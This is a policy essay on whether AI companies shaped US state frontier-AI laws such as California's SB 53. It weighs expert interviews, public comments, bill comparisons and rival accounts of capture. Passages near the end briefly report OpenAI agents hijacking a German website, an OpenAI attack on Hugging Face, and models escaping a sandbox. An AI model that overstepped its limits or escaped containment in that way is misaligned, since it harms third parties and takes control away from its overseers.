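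The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. Wei and colleagues then counted the interviews in which experts named each one.

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape what officials see as the problem and the obvious solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby, hold meetings and testify | 13 |
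| Academic capture | Fund or promote researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Share some information and withhold the rest | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to prestige or technical skill | 7 |
| Media capture | Influence journalists or pay for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, presents or opportunities | 4 |

Of the channels of influence, agenda-setting is the most similar to publishing a policy blueprint. Some experts worried that voluntary documents such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy were already setting the agenda for regulation. The worry was reasonable, since California's legislators later cited companies' voluntary frameworks when they made such documents compulsory. The former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want a law that codified their existing practices, because it would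 cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Anthropic openly made much the same argument when it endorsed SB 53.

These numbers count the experts who thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. Fifteen interviews mentioned agenda-setting and four mentioned donations, but that does not mean agenda-setting is nearly four times as powerful. The table may also have prompted experts to name channels they would not have thought of themselves. Several experts can also have the same case in mind. Two of them independently brought up Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the EU's AI Act.

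Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, but most feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. Companies using regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and in two of those the expert doubted it was happening. One reason for doubt was that AI developers were not yet making money from their products. That reason soon became outdated, since several developers now exceed SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

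The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, so two experts could agree on everything a company did and still disagree about whether the result was regulatory capture.

Later research has relied more on documents. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a project that searched news articles published around large global AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture. News reports depend less on an expert's memory, but journalists covering an international summit would probably miss a committee amendment in Sacramento. Finding a known lobbying technique also doesn't show that it worked.

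### What companies put in public comments

Federal agencies often invite written comments when they consider new rules or guidance. For a November 2026 study, Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related consultations by ten agencies, leaving out very short comments and near-identical ones from mass campaigns. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and tested the model against 101 documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, using statistical models that controlled for comment length.

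In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as companies did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate, and companies mostly cited websites. This suggests that companies were not overwhelming agencies with research.

Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as companies did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies rely on informal sources and their associations make the legal case. Similarly, trade associations objected to SB 53 in detail, while Google took no public position.

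The study also found that 38 commenters, only ten of them businesses, accounted for 55 percent of organisations' citations to their own work. Preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, made up 64 percent of businesses' self-citations, compared with 38.5 percent of universities'.

Citation counts are an imperfect measure of technical information. An engineer who cites nothing can still explain from experience why a proposed test would not work, and an agency may find that more useful than twenty references. Tran and colleagues also had no measure of how the comments affected regulators, because many of the consultations had not led to rules. Their findings apply only indirectly to the state laws, since companies lobbied legislators and governors on those laws, not federal agencies.

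Even an agency's public reply to a comment is weak evidence of influence. In a study of 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, Alexander Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court.

The number of comments a group sends is also a poor guide to its influence. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI in three countries. Firms sent 24 percent of the published comments in Australia and 9 percent in the United States, and the private sector sent 25 percent in Colombia. Individuals sent 74 percent of the US comments, but Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that any of the three governments responded to what people submitted. They looked for public evidence that officials had used the comments,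 so they could have missed changes that officials made without explanation.

### Company requests and the federal AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is easier to study because the government published the plan and the 10,068 comments it received beforehand. The plan is advisory, so getting a request into it did not by itself change the law.

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the comments by type of organisation and outlook, and read 45 of them closely. They found that technology companies generally wanted light regulation but differed in emphasis. Frontier labs and internet platforms tended to stress speed, older business-technology firms stressed responsible use, and Anthropic was unusual in stressing safety. The study appeared a month before the plan, so it could not assess which requests the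 plan adopted. Its "civil society" group also included trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan, so the study is less useful for comparing businesses with other commenters.

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the comments with the final plan using topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They concluded that the plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns, with less prominence for individuals' worries about AI's effect on their lives. This is good evidence about which subjects the administration cared about, but two documents can take opposite sides on the same subject.

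*Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student paper by Dinesh from Georgetown University, compares the plan with comments from seven leading companies. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls, but the plan called for stronger enforcement. A study that compared only topics could have counted this as a success for the companies.

The best matches Dinesh found were specific enough to suggest borrowing, although other organisations may have made the same requests. OpenAI asked for categorical exclusions from federal environmental review, and the plan proposed them for some data-centre projects. Meta asked for a nationwide data-centre permit under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring one.

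Dinesh overstates the case in arguing that such similarities cannot be coincidental because agencies must consider the comments they receive. That duty applies when an agency makes binding rules, and an agency can consider a comment without adopting it. Dinesh also credits Meta with the plan's support for open models, whose weights anyone can download, because none of the other leading companies had discussed them. But the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI and was not one of the seven, had also sent a comment.

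IAPP's *AI in every home* compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. It found that the plan included common requests for AI training, energy infrastructure and cooperation between government and business. The plan left out guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and general safeguards for high-risk uses, although organisations had often asked for them. It also gave high priority to opposing "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned. The administration evidently had its own agenda, and some companies' requests fitted it.

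Anthropic nevertheless said that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect Anthropic’s response" to the consultation, in a statement reprinted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Officials may have borrowed Anthropic's ideas or simply agreed with them. The company had a reason to describe the overlap generously, since it was trying to work with an administration that opposed much of the regulation it wanted.

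### Comparing bills across states

Researchers could check AI laws for borrowed wording with the kind of software already used on model bills. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) did this for states' advice to schools about AI, counting identical phrases of five, eight and ten words and sentences with nearly the same meaning. One example shows copying between a template from TeachAI, an education initiative, and the guidance of West Virginia and Utah. The counts do not show who copied whom, and school guidance is not legislation.

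No comparable study of the frontier AI laws appears to have been published. The closest is San Francisco Public Press's comparison of selected provisions in the New York and California laws.

CSIS compared the contents of bills rather than their wording. It examined nine texts, including six state bills, and found that the strictest approaches had failed while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" had become law. All nine texts required developers to have a safety framework, publish some version of it, and assess and reduce risks, but the proposed kill switch and release bans did not become law.

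The pattern is real, but it rests on only six bills. Newsom vetoed one, three became law, and the other two, in Michigan and Massachusetts, were still pending when CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. The three laws are also not independent of one another. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which the New York and Massachusetts bills moved toward California's text once it was final.

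Comparisons like this also depend on reading the right version of each bill. CSIS gives Illinois's normal deadline for reporting incidents as 15 days, but the enacted law sets it at 72 hours.

### Company influence or political caution?

The pattern CSIS found, in which enacted laws resemble companies' existing practice, fits two explanations. Companies may be able to block any rule they strongly dislike, so they fight rules that would change what they do and tolerate the rest. Or companies may have no influence, and politicians who fear making a serious mistake about a technology they don't understand well may choose rules that companies already follow because they know those rules are workable. CSIS attributes the loss of release bans both to industry opposition and to concern that such rules were too burdensome.

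However, the legislatures passed both SB 1047 and the strict version of RAISE before their governors stopped them, so much of the pattern depends on two people's decisions. Either governor could have acted out of caution, responsiveness to companies, or both.

Individual provisions are better evidence of company influence than whole laws are. Lawmakers' caution is a poor explanation for California's narrow rule on reporting stolen model weights, because reporting every theft would cost companies little and would not delay a model's release. Industry pressure is a better explanation, although no published letter specifically asked for the narrow rule.

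Illinois's audit requirement is the main exception to the pattern CSIS identified, but it fits both explanations. Legislators could pass it without defying the whole industry, and it was less risky because they had concluded that qualified auditors existed.

### What each method can detect

Different methods produce different findings, even about the same provision. SB 53's revenue test is a useful example because the committee connected it to Anthropic in its analysis.

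| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | What it could show about the revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Private contact, pressure and reasons for decisions | The size of the effect | Whether Anthropic suggested the test privately before publishing it |
| Comment analysis | Public requests and the evidence behind them | Requests made elsewhere | Possibly nothing, since Anthropic published the idea in its own proposal |
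| Bill comparison | Which provisions survived and spread | Who asked for them and why | That Anthropic's proposal had a similar test, and that New York and Illinois later adopted California's |

The clearest evidence for the revenue test was a footnote in a committee document, which any of these methods might have missed. To explain why California abandoned the audits, researchers would need to interview someone who took part in the decision.

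General interviews like those of 2024 would not be enough to account for the unexplained changes to the state laws. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl learned more by asking insiders about one document, the EU code, and checking their accounts against lobbying papers. A researcher could do the same for the state laws.

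## Capture or reliance on expertise

People who have read the same bills and letters disagree about whether companies captured these laws. Some critics think developers got the rules cut down to what they were already doing. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. California's policy advisers and some of the companies reply that legislators had to draw on the people who knew how the models worked. Campaigners say they and their allies in the legislature led the effort, and companies accepted what they could no longer stop. These accounts lead to different predictions, and SB 53 has been in force long enough to check some of them.

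### The case that companies narrowed the law

Two months after Newsom signed SB 53, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) listed the law's gaps in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). According to ARI, a company could comply by publishing a framework that says it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks they are unimportant. The company could drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of the framework. If it found that a model already in use posed a serious catastrophic risk, SB 53 itself would not require it to reduce that risk.

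ARI also called SB 53 a good first step, and it did not accuse companies of writing the law. Anyone who argues that the law reflects capture has to explain why it requires so little. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) offers an explanation based on how companies use safety testing. In their account, companies tell legislators that the science of testing is too young for detailed rules, fund research to develop it, and publish safety policies that rely on the results. The research makes the policies look rigorous, and legislators start to treat them as a substitute for regulation. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters light a controlled fire to stop a larger one.

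Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 response to SB 1047, which called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. The argument could be both convenient for the companies and correct, since tests for dangerous capabilities were immature in 2024. Yew and Judge say they are not arguing that the companies' safety methods are necessarily ineffective.

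Yew and Judge's theory fits SB 53 only partly. A company that wanted pure self-regulation would have preferred no statute, and SB 53 lets California fine a company that breaks its published promises. However, the company still chooses what to promise. Drawing on earlier work by Rodrigo Ochigame, Yew and Judge describe the industry's second choice after voluntary rules as technical requirements that do not conflict much with profits, and SB 53 is close to that.

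### The charge that Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals

On 14 October 2025, while still at the White House, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

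Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, summarises Sacks's argument that Anthropic uses fear to obtain strict rules that only it can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models. Sacks also warned that a regulatory agency would leave models waiting for approval while China went ahead.

The concern about capture has a respectable economic basis, because some compliance costs are the same for every company and so weigh more on small ones. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 5 percent of revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue, but less than 0.01 percent at Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. Dickinson argues more generally that laws written for a particular technology entrench incumbents, and prefers to rely on general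 law, such as the rules on fraud and negligence.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. The record mostly supports him. Anthropic's 2025 proposal exempted smaller companies, and SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Brookings estimates that these duties cover five to eight companies. Sacks's claim that Anthropic is responsible for state AI laws is also wrong for the first two states to act. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic registered to lobby in New York only after the legislature passed the RAISE Act.

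Brookings also reports a narrower worry among some investors that customers and buyers may come to expect start-ups to have the same paperwork as large developers, even though the law does not require it. This could happen, but nobody has published evidence of what it costs.

The charge of capture is more plausible if the rivals are other large developers, since Anthropic openly wanted them to follow the same rules. But a member of the public worried about careless developers would want the same, so the motive is weak evidence of whether the law is bad.

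Sacks's argument also requires the fear to be exaggerated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that in 2026 the administration arranged for CAISI to review AI models, and the National Security Agency used a new model to search Microsoft's products for vulnerabilities. The government evidently did not think Anthropic had invented the danger, though the company may still have had selfish reasons for talking about it.

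### The case for relying on developers

The Working Group responded to the shortage of outside knowledge by centring *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on the principle of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a later Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), explains the reasoning. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check these disclosures. Because legislating too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people unprotected, the first law should produce the information legislators need to write the next one.

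This argument supports keeping a particular biology test out of a statute, where it would soon be out of date, but it does little to justify removing the audits. The audits would have checked whether a company kept its own promises, without requiring legislators to know anything about biology. ARI quotes the Working Group's warning that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. Ziosi and colleagues also think California should go beyond SB 53 and build a stronger system for evaluating models.

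Relying on an industry's experts can lead to capture. Dickinson notes that regulators who lack expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance. Officials, researchers and developers are also hiring from the same small group of people. According to the notes on the Carnegie report's contributors, Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the advisers, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, went into state government, at California's Office of Emergency Services.

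Anthropic made a separate argument for turning voluntary practice into law in December 2025, when it wrote that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments as models became more capable or competition intensified. By July 2026, however, a Future of Life Institute index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 does not forbid this, although it requires a company to justify changes to its official framework.

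### The case that advocates led

SB 53's author, Wiener, and its sponsors were working on the subject before most companies supported any state law. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, Wiener returned the next year with SB 53 and used the governor's own experts to make another veto awkward. USSC, an Australian research centre, describes Anthropic as an early supporter of SB 53, OpenAI and Meta as giving it "soft support", and industry lobby groups as still opposed. These positions are roughly what one would expect if companies were adjusting to a bill likely to pass.

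A similar fight took place in 2026 over SB 813, which creates a system of state-approved organisations to check AI models for safety. The policy organisation Fathom sponsored it, safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed it.

A company-friendly provision of that idea was also weakened over time. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written while he was a fellow at Fathom, Ball (2025) proposed that developers who accepted private oversight should be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Under SB 813, a court may consider an audit, but the audit does not settle whether the company is liable.

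This account explains the existence of California's law better than its contents. The sponsors wanted audits but did not get them. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Governor Newsom on a meaningful bill "that he would sign", which suggests that advocates chose the subject but Newsom set the limits.

### What each account predicts

| Account | Cost of complying | Who is exempt | Who opposes the bill | What happens later |
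|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies narrowed the law | Low for companies already publishing | Small companies, and practices that large ones want to keep private | Few large developers by the end | Rules tighten only where companies agree |
| Anthropic burdened its rivals | High, especially for small companies | Few competitors | Start-ups and their investors | Rules spread to smaller companies |
| Lawmakers relied on expertise | Modest, but higher for companies that had done less | Companies unlikely to build the riskiest models | Companies with poor safety practices | Rules tighten as disclosures reveal problems |
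| Advocates led | Higher than companies wanted | Whoever legislators must exempt to pass the bill | Much of the industry at first | Rules tighten when public pressure grows |

The exemptions for start-ups are the clearest evidence against the explanation that AI companies shaped the law to burden their rivals. They help much less in choosing among the other explanations, because a legislator might exempt start-ups out of fairness, caution or political need.

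The opposition is harder to interpret. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still recorded two business groups as opposed outright, in addition to the three that wanted amendments. If companies had designed the law for themselves, their trade associations would have had little reason to keep opposing it. But the largest developers mostly did not join the opposition, as the narrowing account predicts.

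### What SB 53 has cost companies

No frontier developer is known to have published what it spends to comply with SB 53. Wiener argued in a bill analysis published by the California Legislature that the companies the bill covered were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Writing and publishing documents probably costs little by comparison, particularly for companies that already had safety frameworks and system cards.

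The largest possible fine, $1 million, is also small. With revenue running at $65 billion a year, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine alone gives a company little reason to take the law seriously, though it might still do so to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

SB 53 has changed some disclosures, as Anthropic's compliance framework shows. But in a small comparison of framework revisions, Zhu found no sign that companies explained their changes better after the law took effect.

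In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a violation. It said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release (Fortune, 2026). One would expect such a dispute when a company writes the rules by which the state will judge it. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the law, but no penalty is publicly known.

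Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, according to the Legislature's summary, and the first anonymised totals are not due until 2027. State officials said that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below the reporting threshold. Mission Local writes that SB 53 also did not cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website.

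Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told an August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". ARI had predicted this problem, writing that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions if there was no regular check.

The Hugging Face attack has had more visible consequences than SB 53. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, kept some of its largest training runs on hold and added monitoring, according to Kahn. SB 53 required none of these steps. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), although SB 53 gives Alabama no powers. These investigations partly support Dickinson's view that general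 law can deal with new technology. But both began after the damage, which disclosure rules are meant to help prevent.

### Whether the rules have tightened

Since SB 53 passed, Illinois has added audits and New York has created an office with power to write regulations. California has legislated more slowly, though Governor Newsom has changed his position considerably. On 18 September 2026 he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, which CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

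The recommendations followed two months later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for the state to set mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training through use, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

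None of these recommendations is law yet. Two audit measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, have become law, but Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 is voluntary, and AB 1405's register of auditors starts in 2029.

This looks like what the Working Group wanted, a light first law followed by stronger ones. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". However, the evidence that changed the debate came from Hugging Face, which found the intrusion itself, and OpenAI, which chose to disclose its role, rather than from SB 53's incident reports. If both companies had kept quiet, California would not have learned through SB 53 what had happened.

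A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years. Wiener believes the bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but nobody can know whether its audits and safety duties would have prevented the attack.

Companies may have influenced the later tightening too, because they had started asking for some of it. OpenAI wanted SB 53 strengthened in August 2026, and it had apparently endorsed both audit bills before Newsom signed them. A better test of company influence will be whether California lets officials shut down a model immediately, a power that Anthropic's October draft would have left to a federal court. If legislators enact that over the companies' objections, it will be hard to argue that companies can veto any rule they strongly dislike.

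### Why a law can suit companies and the public

Companies sometimes want a law because it stops them from doing something each would otherwise feel forced to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers are deciding whether to run a $20 million safety test before a release. If only one skips the test, it gets to market first and takes $30 million of the other's profit. Every untested release also costs each company $15 million on average, because an accident would damage the whole industry.

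| One company's result, in millions of dollars | Rival tests | Rival skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | −20 | −65 |
| Company skips the test | +15 | −30 |

Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and lose $30 million each, when testing would have limited the loss to $20 million each. A law requiring both to test would leave each company $10 million better off. The public would gain too, because fewer dangerous models would reach the market. Both companies could lobby for this law, and even draft it, without harming anyone.

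Suppose a stricter test costs each company $60 million and prevents another $200 million of harm to other people that the companies would not have to pay for. The public should want this test, since it costs the two companies only $80 million more in total. But both companies would prefer no law to one that requires it. Their support for the weaker law shows only that it is better for them than no law, not that it is enough.

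*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a formal model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. In the model, suitable safety standards for both companies act as a commitment and can improve both safety and performance. Weak standards that apply only to the second company can make the technology less safe than it would be with no regulation.

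SB 53 avoids that mistake because it regulates the companies that build the models. But the benefits in both examples come from a minimum standard, which SB 53 does not set.

### Proposed safeguards

After their 2024 interviews, Wei and colleagues recommended countering industry influence with more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access for civil society groups. None of these measures would stop legislators from consulting companies.

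The easiest remedy would be for committees to disclose drafting help by publishing any text that outsiders supplied, with the sender's name. California's privacy committee came close to this when it cited Anthropic for the revenue test. If it had done the same for every clause, the public would know whether a company had asked for the narrow rule on stolen model weights. People could still get around a disclosure rule by making suggestions over the phone.

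Independent technical staff would help legislators and regulators judge whether a company's objection is true. In *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme. Such staff also need the legal power to demand records, so that they do not have to accept a company's terms for an investigation. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack, but Mission Local reports that it limited them to an 18-day period, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also had to agree not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

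Public funding could let groups without wealthy backers follow technical negotiations for months, as companies do. California already has a model in utility regulation, where the state can make a utility pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to a decision. In Brussels, funding would have solved only part of the problem, because civil society groups did not get their own workshop on the EU code until after the third draft. It also would not have helped much in Sacramento in August 2025, when the Appropriations Committee decided in private to remove SB 53's audit requirement.
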